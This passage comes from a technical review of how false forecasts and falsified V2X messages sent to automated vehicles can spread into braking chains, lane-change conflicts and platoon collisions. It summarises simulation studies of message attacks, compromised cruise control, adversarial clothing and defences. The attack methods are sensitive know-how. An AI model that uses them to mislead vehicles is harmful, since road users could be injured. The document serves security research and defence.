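C may brake only briefly, because a false forecast can disappear in the next planning cycle. If C brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second, it slows by 2 m/s. A driver who was 20 metres behind and takes 1.2 seconds to react is still about 18 metres away when they respond. Nobody is in immediate danger, but the drop in speed spreads to the vehicles behind and may grow as it does.

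A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Most of the evidence concerns adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver-assistance system that keeps a set time gap to the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe such a system with the equation

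$$\dot v = k_1\,(s - \eta - Tv) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v)$$

Here $\dot v$ is the car's acceleration, $s$ the gap, $\eta$ the gap at standstill and $T$ the desired time gap. The numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car corrects errors in its gap and its speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, review the general condition for string stability. Applied to this equation without any sensor delay, it becomes

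$$k_1T^2 + 2k_2T \geq 2$$

With $k_1$ and $k_2$ both at 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is only 1.05, so disturbances grow. The same controller would need a gap of about 2.3 seconds to be string stable. A stronger response to changes in the other car's speed would also help, but passengers may find it less comfortable. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial systems are unstable because manufacturers have favoured comfort and smooth driving, which makes the systems slow to respond.

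Gunter and colleagues tested the adaptive cruise control (ACC) of seven 2018 car models over more than 1,200 miles. All seven were string unstable, meaning that they amplified changes in the speed of the car ahead. They then drove seven identical cars with ACC behind a lead car. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph (10 km/h), the slowdown grew to 25 mph (40 km/h) by the end of the line, and the last car's ACC switched off. Its driver had to take over just as the traffic ahead was slowing most. Korbmacher and colleagues, citing the later journal version, give 19 mph instead of 25. By either figure, the slowdown grew by roughly a fifth with each car.

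String stability and Brill's condition both relate the gap between vehicles to the speed of the response, but neither guarantees the other. String stability usually describes small changes around a steady speed, while Brill's condition describes a full stop with limited brakes. Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, point out that a line of vehicles can reduce small disturbances and still be unsafe under hard braking, because a controller may request more force than the brakes can supply. For example, if C brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s, a lorry behind it that can manage only 6 m/s² needs a headway half a second longer than its reaction time, even if it normally follows smoothly.

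An unstable system can also be harmless in a short line. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) examined a luxury electric car whose ACC was string unstable. In simulations of a slow-down, the disturbance shrank in lines of moderate length and grew only in longer ones. This happens because an unstable system amplifies oscillations at some frequencies and reduces those at others. Whether C's brief braking grows therefore depends on its timing as well as its strength.

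These tests covered driver-assistance systems, not fully self-driving cars, whose following behaviour may differ.

### When a car leaves its lane

A driver who can't stop in time may swerve, as in the 11 filmed waves. Swerving prevents a crash in the original lane but can start another chain in the next lane. C may also leave its lane immediately if its planner scores that move best.

Suppose a car called E is in the neighbouring lane, driving at 25 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 37.5 metres. C is 4.5 metres long and moves into the middle of this gap, leaving 16.5 metres in front of E. The outcome depends mainly on how much speed C has already lost:

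| C's speed as it enters | Distance E closes before braking (1.2 s) | Braking E then needs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 0 m | None, unless C slows down |
| 20 m/s | 6 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 12 m | 11 m/s² |

In the last row, E can't avoid C by braking, so a swerve late in a hard stop is much more dangerous to the neighbouring lane than an early one. Even in the first row, E's headway has dropped from 1.5 seconds to less than 0.7, so E has little room if C brakes next.

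E must now either brake, which exposes the cars behind it to the braking chain, or move into a third lane, where another driver has to make the same choice. The chain can therefore branch. Let $R$ be the average number of further vehicles that each unsafe move forces into an unsafe move of their own. If $R$ is below one, the expected total, including the first vehicle, is $1/(1-R)$, which is two vehicles when $R$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If $R$ is one or more, only the amount of nearby traffic limits the expected total. The Minneapolis data don't provide a value for $R$ because the analysis covered only one lane.

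If C accelerates instead of braking, the danger is mostly ahead of it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for two seconds would reduce C's headway to B from 0.8 seconds to about 0.55. B's driver may not notice, since people and cruise control systems mainly respond to the vehicle in front. But if B notices and swerves, the disruption spreads to vehicles in the next lane. If B has to brake for some other reason, C has much less room to stop.

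Cars that steer by following the vehicle ahead can pass on sideways errors too. In *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons*, Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026) studied lines of vehicles in which only the first tracks the intended path and each follower copies the path its predecessor drove. They proved that, with the standard steering method they analysed, onboard sensors alone can't guarantee that errors measured at the same point on the road shrink from one vehicle to the next. Even if the first vehicle is exactly on the path, a small error in its heading pushes the second one off it. This matters more for closely spaced groups that rely on the leader than for ordinary cars that can detect lane markings themselves. Radio messages can reduce the errors but create further ways to mislead such groups.

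### Mixed traffic with human drivers

For years to come, most of the vehicles around a misled car will probably have human drivers, who are not string stable either. In a 2008 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, 22 drivers set out on a circular track at an even speed and soon formed a traffic jam, although there was no obstacle. In a similar experiment with 21 vehicles, a single automated car that kept a long gap removed much of the stop-and-go movement.

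*Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) gives the condition under which an automated car can stabilize a line of traffic. Each vehicle multiplies the size of a speed oscillation by a factor that depends on the oscillation's frequency. The line is stable if the product of these factors is at most one at every frequency. If four human drivers each enlarge an oscillation by 10%, it grows by 46%, so an automated car ahead of them must pass on no more than 68% of it to keep the line stable. This protection doesn't work if the automated car causes the disturbance.

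*Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (Gunter, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulates traffic in which an adversary has altered the adaptive cruise control (ACC) software of some cars before they were sold. The altered cars occasionally brake for no reason. The strongest version of the attack slows them at 1 m/s² for ten seconds, which is gentle compared with the braking in the forecast attacks. The simulation covers almost three kilometres of a real US interstate with four to five lanes, ramps and lane changes. A fifth of the vehicles use ACC, and the altered ones make up 1% to 4% of all traffic.

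In moderate congestion, the attack reduced average speed by more than 7%. In dense traffic, it reduced the number of vehicles getting through by up to 3%, but its effect on average speed was unclear. The weaker versions did little in light or moderate traffic. The paper separately illustrates what happens when one car slows down on a single-lane road. The disturbance grew and moved backwards in dense traffic but soon disappeared in lighter traffic.

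The altered cars braked without a false forecast, so the study doesn't measure how easily an adversary can cause one. It does show that unnecessary braking by some cars can slow many more, even in traffic with human drivers and lane changes. There was no chain of crashes, because the adversary wanted to stay unnoticed and the software let the normal cruise control brake harder when necessary. The effects also came from many altered cars over 100 minutes rather than from one mistake.

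A detector trained on simulated GPS records of normal driving missed most of the altered cars. When the attacks were extreme, it found groups of unusual vehicles but couldn't distinguish the altered cars from the ones reacting to them. After a cascade, an investigator who looks only at speeds could have the same difficulty.

How the vehicles behind are powered may matter too. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, simulated six attacks on cars with ACC on a circular road. In every scenario, lines of electric cars varied less in speed and recovered faster than lines of petrol or diesel cars.

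### When drivers plan from different models

In the braking chain, each vehicle simply reacts to the one ahead. A more sophisticated planner also considers how others will respond to its own moves, and its plan can fail if the others have a different picture of the situation. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, analysed this mathematically. Each agent has its own model of everyone's interests, uses it to work out what everyone will do, and then carries out its own part. The "game-to-real gap" is the agent's actual cost minus the cost it expected:

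$$J_i(u^\circ) - J_i(u^{(i)})$$

Here $u^{(i)}$ is the set of actions agent $i$ predicted, and $u^\circ$ is the set of actions the agents actually take. The two can differ even when agent $i$ has a perfect model, because other agents' mistakes change what those agents do.

Ferguson and colleagues studied networks in which the cost to agent $i$ is

$$J_i(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}u_i^2 - u_i\Bigl(\sum_{j} P_{ij}u_j + \epsilon_i\Bigr)$$

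when each action is a single number. $P_{ij}$ is the strength of agent $j$'s influence on agent $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is an outside influence. They proved that an arbitrarily small disagreement about the outside influences can produce an arbitrarily large gap. The same is true of disagreements about the strength of the connections.

Suppose two agents influence each other with strength $p$, and both outside influences are 1. If the second agent wrongly believes that both outside influences are $1-\delta$, the first agent's gap is $p\delta/(1-p)^2$. With an error of 1%, the gap is 0.02 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.9 when $p$ is 0.9, and 99 when $p$ is 0.99. The gap grows because the error passes back and forth between the agents' expectations and fades more slowly when their influence is stronger. But the benefit that the first agent expected also grows, from 2 to 50 to 5,000, so in this example the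 agent never loses more than about 2% of it. The absolute loss can therefore be arbitrarily large while the relative loss stays small, although the relative loss can also be large in other networks.

An error about a less influential agent can do more harm than an error about the most influential one. In a network of ten agents, Ferguson and colleagues gave agent 4 a false belief about the outside influence on one other agent. Agent 4's gap was 3.11 when the false belief concerned agent 5, the most central in the network, and 3.78 when it concerned the less central agent 3. The formula also shows that two agents, such as B and C, can lose by holding different beliefs about what a third, A, will do.

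The analysis is only loosely comparable to traffic. Its agents choose once, while a self-driving car replans several times a second. It also assumes that outcomes worsen smoothly, whereas a crash is suddenly much worse than a near miss. The analysis gives a reason to expect that small errors matter more where vehicles depend strongly on each other, as they do when merging, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens on a road.

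### When a chain grows and when it dies out

Brill's condition depends on a running total, which can grow over several cars and then shrink at a single large gap. If the third follower in the earlier table had a headway of 2 seconds instead of 0.8, the total would return to zero, and that driver would need to brake at only 4 m/s², the same as C. A crash somewhere in the line becomes certain as the line gets longer if the average reaction time is longer than the average headway, but if it is shorter, even an endless line may have no crash.

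Headways are shortest when the road is carrying about as many vehicles per hour as it can. On an almost empty road the gaps are long, and in a jam the cars move so slowly that even short gaps take a long time to cross. *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* calculates that an average reaction time of 1.5 seconds is longer than the headways at roughly 24 to 35 vehicles per kilometre of lane. The chance that a stopping wave causes a crash peaks at about 8%, near 32 vehicles per kilometre. In the Minneapolis records, crashes and near-crashes were most likely at a similar density, between 34 and 40.

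The same paper repeats the calculation for a line of cars with automatic emergency braking, which responds after about 1.04 seconds. The cars also have the adaptive cruise control of a model that Gunter and colleagues tested in 2019. At the shortest gap setting, headways were shorter than the braking system's response time at densities of about 33 to 45 vehicles per kilometre. At the longest setting, about two seconds, the calculated chance of a crash was practically zero.

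That result depends on the emergency system activating promptly. Korbmacher and colleagues cite tests in Sweden in which ordinary ACC took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond. If the cars behind C relied on ACC alone, even a two-second gap could be too short to keep the required braking from increasing.

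## False messages and shared plans between connected vehicles

In the cases so far, each car used its own sensors to predict what the others would do. Cars with radios can also tell each other what they plan to do. Engineers call this V2X ("vehicle to everything") because vehicles also exchange messages with roadside equipment. If C plans from what A transmits, an adversary can mislead C with false messages, without crafted driving, camouflage or roadside objects.

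### What connected vehicles send

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes three message types defined by the European standards body ETSI. A Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) gives the sender's position, speed and heading, as does the Basic Safety Message used in North America. A Collective Perception Message (CPM) lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected, such as pedestrians the receiver can't see. A Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) warns of a hazard, such as a car braking hard.

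These messages mostly describe the present, so the receiver still has to forecast. Newer standards also let a car transmit its planned path, which gives the receiver a forecast without having to compute one. The engineering association SAE published the first edition of one such standard, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, in March 2023. ETSI recently decided that cars may add their future path to the CAM about once a second.

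Cars can also use shared plans to negotiate. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a lane change. At least once a second, every car broadcasts its planned path for the next few seconds. A car that wants to change lanes compares its preferred path with the ones it has received. If another car is in the way but could make room, the first car sends it a request every tenth of a second. The request lapses if no acceptance arrives within half a second. If the other car accepts, it brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. The first car waits for a large enough gap, checks that the move is still safe, and changes lanes. The procedure takes at most eight seconds.

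An earlier simulation study, *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025), compared shared plans with a simple forecast that neighbours keep their speed, on a motorway with three lanes in each direction. At 15 vehicles per kilometre of lane, 57% of coordinated lane changes succeeded with the simple forecast and 85% with shared plans. At 25 vehicles per kilometre, the figures were 41% and 79%. The shared-plan results are close to a best case, because the researchers calculated the neighbours' future paths with the same software that moved them.

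Both simulations assume that every car sends its real plan. Plan sharing would spare a dishonest car most of the work of an attack. Tan and colleagues needed up to 162 seconds of computing to push a forecast close to a future they had chosen, but A can simply state that future in a message. C's sensors will eventually show that A isn't moving over. However, C can't check the announced move until it is due to begin, and by then C may already have accelerated or braked.

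A false request for room would probably do less harm, since the car that accepts it slows by only 2 m/s. But that slowdown could grow as it passes down a line of traffic that isn't string stable.

### Why a signature is not enough

Connected vehicles can sign their messages digitally. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code, called a signature, from the message. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key and a certificate that identifies the key's owner. A valid signature shows that the certified sender produced the message and that nobody has changed it since.

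Such checks work well against outsiders. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) simulated aircraft that coordinate by radio, with and without them. In one test with forged messages, the aircraft with checks rejected all 166,744 invalid messages, while those without checks accepted 163,874. Results for replayed old messages were similar.

A message's signature does not show that its contents are true. *A CAD Framework for Simulation of Network Level Attack on Platoons* (Koley, Adhikary and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary that poses as a legitimate vehicle, obtains a certificate, and then sends false positions and speeds. Malicious software in an honest owner's car could also send false data.

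A false message doesn't have to come from a malicious sender. Roadside objects could make one car's lidar register a parked vehicle as pulling out. If that car shares the detection in a collective perception message (CPM), it will sign a false report, and cars that never passed the objects may act on it. Any unsafe moves they made would still be direct effects.

### A simulation of 76 message attacks

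Gaber and colleagues built a simulation in which false messages can change how vehicles drive, and those vehicles then send messages about their changed movement. The simulation links the traffic simulator SUMO to a simulated radio network. In one simulated hour, 1,870 vehicles use the roads. Of these, 374 are attackers, and 150 of the others act on the messages they receive.

Those 150 vehicles run three applications. The car-following application sets a target speed from the reported position and motion of whichever vehicle appears to be ahead. The braking application requests braking when it receives a relevant emergency-braking warning, and the junction application checks for conflicts at junctions. When several applications request a speed at once, the braking application takes priority, then the junction application, then the car-following application.

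The researchers wrote 76 attack profiles and grouped them into nine suites. Attackers may misreport their speed, claim to be longer or wider than they are, replay old data, flood the radio channel, or invent "ghost" vehicles. The researchers ran each suite separately, then all nine together, and compared the results with those from an attack-free run.

| Run | Profiles | Vehicles that acted on attacked messages | Collisions | Attack-associated collisions |
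|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position and disappearance | 5 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 7 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 6 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate | 19 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 18 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed or old data | 3 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding | 3 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghosts | 7 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on specific applications | 8 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
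| All suites together | 76 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

A collision counts as attack-associated if either vehicle was following a command based on an attacked message at the time. This association doesn't prove the message caused the crash.

Only the speed suite differed clearly from the run without attacks, with 39 more collisions. The heading suite had nine more, even though none was attack-associated, and the suite aimed at specific applications had six fewer, so differences of that size may be due to chance. In the speed suite, at least 22 of the 39 extra collisions involved no vehicle that was acting on an attacked message at the time. Earlier reactions to attacked messages may have led to some of these, but one run isn't enough to distinguish such effects from chance.

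Vehicles can also come close to crashing more often while the number of collisions stays the same. The vehicle-dimensions run and the combined run each had 66 collisions, the same as without attacks. But they had 861 and 859 encounters in which the time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they continued as assumed, fell below 1.5 seconds. That is about 8% more than the 794 without attacks.

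In one crash in the speed suite, a stationary attacker reported a speed of 46.19 m/s (166 km/h). The vehicle behind was moving at 0.57 m/s, but its following application used the report to request 18 m/s. It accelerated and hit the attacker two seconds later, at 6.57 m/s.

### A true message that passes on the effect

The combined run contains a sequence that comes closer to a cascade. It involves two ordinary vehicles that the paper calls A and B. (Here A is not the adversary.)

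1. At 1,357.36 seconds, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 m/s².
2. A's following application used this report to request a speed of 1.16 m/s, and A began to move.
3. A's next message gave its real movement, with no false data.
4. B received that message at 1,358.31 seconds. Its application requested 2.79 m/s, and B accelerated from rest.

During this sequence, B based its commands on A's true messages, not directly on the attacker's. An investigator who checked every message B acted on would have found nothing false. Correcting the messages B received wouldn't have helped, because A really was moving.

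The records link B's command to A's message and A's command to the attacker, which is good evidence of how the effect passed between vehicles. But the paper reports no collision or near miss involving B in this sequence, and the evidence doesn't show that B's indirect reaction was unsafe. The sequence therefore doesn't meet the definition of a cascade used here. It also covers only one step beyond A, the vehicle that the attacker misled.

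The set-up makes these results hard to apply to real roads. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario and the same random seeds in every run. A fifth of all vehicles were attackers, far more than one corrupted vehicle. Message security was off, so the results include forged identities that signatures might have blocked.

The researchers also disabled SUMO's safe-speed check for the 150 vehicles whenever an application command was active. That check normally stops a simulated vehicle from driving into the one ahead. A real car's radar would probably have detected the stationary vehicle in the speed-suite crash, regardless of its messages. The missing check may also help explain the 66 collisions that occurred without an attack.

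The applications used reported motion instead of a learned forecast. The study therefore shows how a false report can affect a second vehicle through the first one's reaction, but it doesn't test whether a corrupted neural-network forecast would do the same.

### Platoons

Vehicles depend on each other's messages most in a platoon, a group that drives in a line with small gaps to save fuel and road space. A typical platoon controller sets the acceleration $u_i$ of vehicle $i$ from the position $s$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ reported by the vehicle ahead, $i-1$:

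$$u_i = k_1(s_{i-1} - s_i - d - hv_i) + k_2(v_{i-1} - v_i) + k_3(a_{i-1} - a_i)$$

$d$ is the gap at standstill, $h$ is the time headway, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ set how strongly the vehicle responds to each difference. If $k_1$ is 0.5, a vehicle that reports its position four metres too far forward makes its follower accelerate by an extra 2 m/s².

Koley and colleagues describe four communication patterns. In the simplest, each vehicle receives data only from the one directly ahead. In the other three, each vehicle also receives data from the leader, the vehicle two places ahead, or both. They write that false data would have a "cascading effect" on every vehicle connected to the attacker through the network.

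False data from a platoon's lead vehicle can affect its followers directly or indirectly. If the leader sends the data to every follower, it can mislead several at once. If only the first follower receives it, the vehicles further back react to that follower's real movement. A platoon in which every vehicle receives the leader's messages may react faster to genuine braking, but one false message from the leader can mislead all of its members.

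### Planning from a neighbour's announced path

Some platoons use distributed model predictive control. Each vehicle forecasts a short period ahead, chooses the accelerations that best meet its control objectives, carries out the first one, and repeats the calculation moments later. It forecasts the gap ahead using the states and plans its neighbours report.

Choudhury (2023), in *Exploring Attack Resilience in Distributed Platoon Controllers with Model Predictive Control*, studied a platoon with a leader and six followers. The cost rises with errors in spacing, differences in speed, and strong acceleration or braking. The controller also enforces a minimum gap at the next step, $k+1$:

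$$x_{i-1}(k+1) - x_i(k+1) \geq L + p\tau v_i(k+1)$$

where $x$ is position, $L$ is the length of a vehicle, $\tau$ is the length of a step, and $p$ sets how much the gap grows with speed. The limit protects vehicle $i$ only if the forecast position of the vehicle ahead is right. If false data place that vehicle five metres too far forward, the plan can satisfy the limit on paper while the real gap is five metres too short.

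Switching off a suspicious radio link doesn't fully solve the problem. Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, point out that a platooning controller that relies on shared plans needs the planned path of the vehicle ahead. A vehicle that falls back on its own sensors no longer has a plan to pass on, so the vehicle behind it also loses the path it needs.

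### Attacks on one vehicle and on several

Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated nine vehicles on a single-lane road with a desired speed of 10 m/s. Each vehicle considers up to three vehicles ahead, calculates how much it could safely accelerate if each were directly in front, and uses the lowest result.

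This rule prevents a false gap from causing a crash as long as the data about the vehicle directly ahead are true. But it also lets one false report about any of the three slow the vehicle down.

The researchers first attacked only vehicle 5:

| False information or command given to vehicle 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| The three vehicles ahead are 80 m further away than they are | Hits vehicle 4 after 53 s |
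| The vehicles ahead are driving at a tenth of their real speed | No crash; vehicle 6 reaches the 600 m mark 3.9 s late |
| No vehicles are ahead | Hits vehicle 4 after about 43 s |
| Brake at 2 m/s² for 10 s | No crash; vehicle 6 reaches the 600 m mark 11.4 s late |

They then attacked three vehicles at once. Vehicle 4 received data showing the vehicle ahead 60 metres closer than it was, vehicle 5 was forced to accelerate at 2 m/s², and vehicle 8 could no longer detect anything in front. Vehicle 8 hit vehicle 7 within five seconds, and vehicle 5 hit vehicle 4 after 25 seconds.

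The result was worse than in any of the single attacks, but it wasn't a cascade, because in both crashes the vehicle that hit the one ahead was itself under attack. The delays to vehicle 6 in the single attacks are better evidence that effects can spread, since nobody had attacked that vehicle, but they don't show that it made an unsafe move.

Silwal and colleagues conclude that attacks that cause acceleration are more dangerous than attacks that cause braking. Their simulation makes braking look safer than it is because it leaves out reaction times, so a chain of braking never starts. In the simulation, the adversary controls the attacked vehicles' sensors as well as their radio messages, which is far harder than just sending a false message.

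### Estimating and removing the false data

Some platoon controllers estimate how much of a received value is false and subtract that amount. In *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack*, Ansari Bonab, Gedefaw and Khajenejad (2026) do this for the acceleration command that a vehicle receives from the one ahead. A small neural network updates the estimate during driving, and radar supplies upper and lower bounds on the actual position of the vehicle ahead. The design assumes that the false data change smoothly and stay within some limit, that radar errors stay within known bounds, and that all vehicles behave identically. The researchers tested it only in simulation.

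Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, allow an adversary to corrupt every link in the platoon and to make the false values as large as they like. Each sender transmits a second signal, calculated from its true state by a formula that changes on a schedule known to both vehicles. The receiver compares this signal with the reported state to estimate the false part. Eslami and Yu prove that the remaining error eventually satisfies

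$$\lVert \text{error} \rVert \leq c\,\bar d$$

where $\bar d$ is the fastest rate at which the false data change and $c$ depends on the design. A constant false value therefore disappears completely in the end, however large it is, while a rapidly changing one leaves a larger error.

In one simulation, a leader and seven followers travelled at 20 m/s with normal gaps of 29 metres. When slowly changing false data shifted the reported positions by 20 metres or more on every link, the smallest gap was 25.9 metres with the correction and 3.6 metres without it. Another attack targeted only the link to the fourth follower. With the correction, the disturbance in the last vehicle's acceleration was 24% as large as in the fourth follower's. Without it, the disturbance was 99% as large, so almost all of it reached vehicles that had received no false data.

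The proof covers average acceleration over a long period, not sudden peaks, and it doesn't rule out collisions. Eslami and Yu leave message delays, limits on braking, and tests with real vehicles to future work.

The method also seems better suited to messages altered in transit than to a dishonest sender, which knows the schedule and could calculate a second signal that matches its false position. Signatures already protect against alteration in transit, so the harder problem is a dishonest sender with a valid certificate.

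### Limiting what a message can do

Lyons and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't require the follower to recognise a lie. Their controller has one part that uses only the vehicle's own sensors and another that adds a response to the acceleration reported by the vehicle ahead. A safety filter limits the second part. In effect, the follower ignores the message and brakes fully when the measured gap $g$ and the closing speed $\Delta v$ satisfy

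$$g \leq \frac{v_{\max}}{b_{\max}}\,\Delta v$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the vehicle's top speed and $b_{\max}$ its hardest braking. With the paper's values of 100 km/h and about 7.8 m/s², the fraction is 3.5 seconds. At a gap of six metres, the follower can therefore approach at no more than about 1.7 m/s before it brakes fully.

An adversary might try to exploit this rule to cause needless emergency braking. A second limit makes that harder by capping how much a message can make the follower accelerate. To trigger the braking, the adversary would have to mislead the follower into accelerating and also make the vehicle ahead brake.

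Lyons and colleagues proved that the follower will not hit the vehicle ahead, even if nobody detects the attack. They also simulated 11 vehicles driving at 90 km/h with six-metre gaps, and replaced every acceleration message with constant, oscillating or random false values. After 100 seconds, the leader braked as hard as it could. The table shows how often the vehicles avoided a collision during that stop.

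| Controller | Constant false data | Oscillating false data | Random false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Predictive control, planning 1 s ahead | 54% | 28% | 50% |
| Predictive control, planning 2 s ahead | 8% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Earlier attack-resistant controller | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before the leader braked, nearly all vehicles had avoided collisions, whichever controller they used. False data that seem harmless in steady driving can thus leave a platoon unable to cope with the next emergency. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other controllers, because the researchers tuned the predictive ones by hand and full emergency braking falls outside the assumptions of the earlier attack-resistant one.

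They also tested their controller on four small robots driving at about 1 m/s. The leader falsely reported full acceleration and full braking, switching between them every five seconds. The second robot moved closer and fell back but never hit the leader. In a further test, the robots detected the attack within a few seconds and then ignored the false data. The method can also move a vehicle that sends false data to the back of the platoon, where no other vehicle follows it.

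The guarantee depends on accurate sensors, equally strong brakes and an immediate response. At 90 km/h, a 0.24-second delay would use up the entire six-metre gap if both vehicles braked equally hard.

Under those conditions, the guarantee also holds when the vehicle ahead brakes because of its own false forecast. Its messages about that braking would be true, so a method that only removes false data would have nothing to correct. The follower in this design keeps its distance using its own measurements, so it can stop in time whatever the reason for the braking. The design doesn't protect an ordinary car behind the platoon, whose driver still has to react in time.

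## How chain effects are measured

Displacement error, the distance between a vehicle's forecast and actual positions, doesn't show how dangerous a wrong forecast is. If C's model wrongly expects a parked car to pull out on a street that C never enters, the forecast can be several metres off without putting anyone at risk. A much smaller error about a vehicle in the next lane can make C brake in front of a lorry.

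### Regret

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, proposed judging a forecast by how much it worsens the car's own driving. Their measure, regret, compares what the car did with the best it could have done had it known how everyone else would move:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{a} R(a, h) - R(\hat a, h)$$

Here $h$ is the actual movement of the other road users, $\hat a$ is the path the car took, and $R$ is the reward the planner uses to rate a path. A wrong forecast causes no regret if it still leads to the best decision.

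In the earlier example, the true expected penalty was 8 for C's hard braking and 2 for continuing. The regret, calculated from these expected penalties instead of actual outcomes, is 6. If the same false forecast makes C leave its lane, which has a true expected penalty of 65, the regret is 63.

Raw rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, a car expected a stopped truck to accelerate, began a lane change and crashed. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at a junction. The regret was 11.4 for the crash and 11.7 for the swerve, so the swerve ranked as slightly worse. Nakamura and colleagues therefore converted each reward into a probability,

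$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a,h)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a',h)}}$$

and took the difference between probabilities instead. This gave 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

The regret measure was tested on 96 simulated scenes in which a planner used AgentFormer's forecasts. Only about 35% of the 20 scenes with the largest displacement errors were also among the 20 with the highest regret. In one scene that had a large displacement error but was not in the high-regret group, most of the error came from a distant vehicle that the model repeatedly forecast would change lanes. Retraining the model on the 20 scenes with the highest regret cut collision cost by 65% in high-regret test scenes, compared with 33% for retraining on 20 random scenes, but only three test scenes had high regret.

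Even a displacement error of zero doesn't guarantee safe driving. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi and colleagues gave two planners perfect forecasts in 50 difficult scenes. The planner that considers only the most probable future still caused a collision in six scenes (12%), while the one that keeps backup plans for less likely futures caused a collision in one (2%).

Regret measures the outcome only for the misled car, and the calculation keeps everyone else's movements unchanged, so it does not measure cascades. If C brakes and the third car behind it crashes, C's regret may not include that crash. The calculation also cannot show what the third car would have done if C had kept going.

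### When a misled model doesn't stop the car

An attack can also change what a model detects without much effect on the driving. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated pedestrians whose T-shirts showed a red camellia, altered so that an object detector would mistake it for a stop sign. The tests used one junction in the CARLA driving simulator and Simlingo, the only one of 27 available driving systems that obeyed real stop signs as required. The table shows how often the car made a full stop for a sign that wasn't there, out of 10 runs for each version.

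| Picture on the shirts | One pedestrian, standing | One pedestrian, walking | Two pedestrians, standing | Two pedestrians, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single pedestrian in the altered shirt affected the model but never caused a full stop. When the pedestrian stood still, Simlingo's output included about 18 stop-sign reports per run with the altered flower and 10 with a plain shirt. Two standing pedestrians produced more reports than two walking ones (about 26 per run versus 22), but only the walking pair made the car stop. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that walking alongside the car kept the pattern in view longer, so the car had already slowed before it reached the junction.

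The headline rate of 50% is less impressive when compared with the results for the comparison shirts. If the hidden pattern had no effect, a difference at least as large as 5 against 3 would occur by chance about 65% of the time, and one at least as large as 5 against 1 would occur 14% of the time. The study also concerns false stop signs, not false forecasts, and it doesn't measure how traffic behind the car reacted.

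### The paired-run test

A sound test for a cascade runs the same traffic twice and changes only C's forecast of A. A should drive the crafted trajectory in both runs, because other drivers can see its unusual motion and may react to it. In the first run, the tester gives C the true future of A, which is known because A follows a script. In the second, C uses the false forecast from its own model. All the other vehicles receive A's true future in both runs.

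The starting positions, routes and random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulation's random choices) must also be the same in both runs. The runs should then be identical until C acts on the false forecast.

The tester next compares each vehicle's behavior in the two runs. A move counts as an indirect effect if it is unsafe, happens only in the run with the false forecast, and comes from a vehicle that received no corrupted input. To check the last condition, the tester needs a record of what every vehicle received, because C might pass on false information by radio. The simulation by Gaber and colleagues keeps this record by giving each transmitted message an identifier that also appears in the receiver's log.

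In a third run, every car forecasts A's path with its own model. This run shows what the attack would do when it can mislead several cars. Any additional unsafe moves may be direct effects of the attack, so they don't count towards the cascade.

### Measuring the chain

Three numbers describe most of what happens in a line of traffic. The number of links is the number of steps from the misled car to the last vehicle that makes an unsafe move. The number of vehicles affected includes those that reacted safely. The third number shows whether the danger grows or shrinks from one vehicle to the next. If $b_n$ is the hardest braking that vehicle $n$ needs to avoid the vehicle ahead at any point in a run, then

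$$\Delta_n = b_n^{\text{false}} - b_n^{\text{true}} \qquad g_n = \frac{\Delta_n}{\Delta_{n-1}}$$

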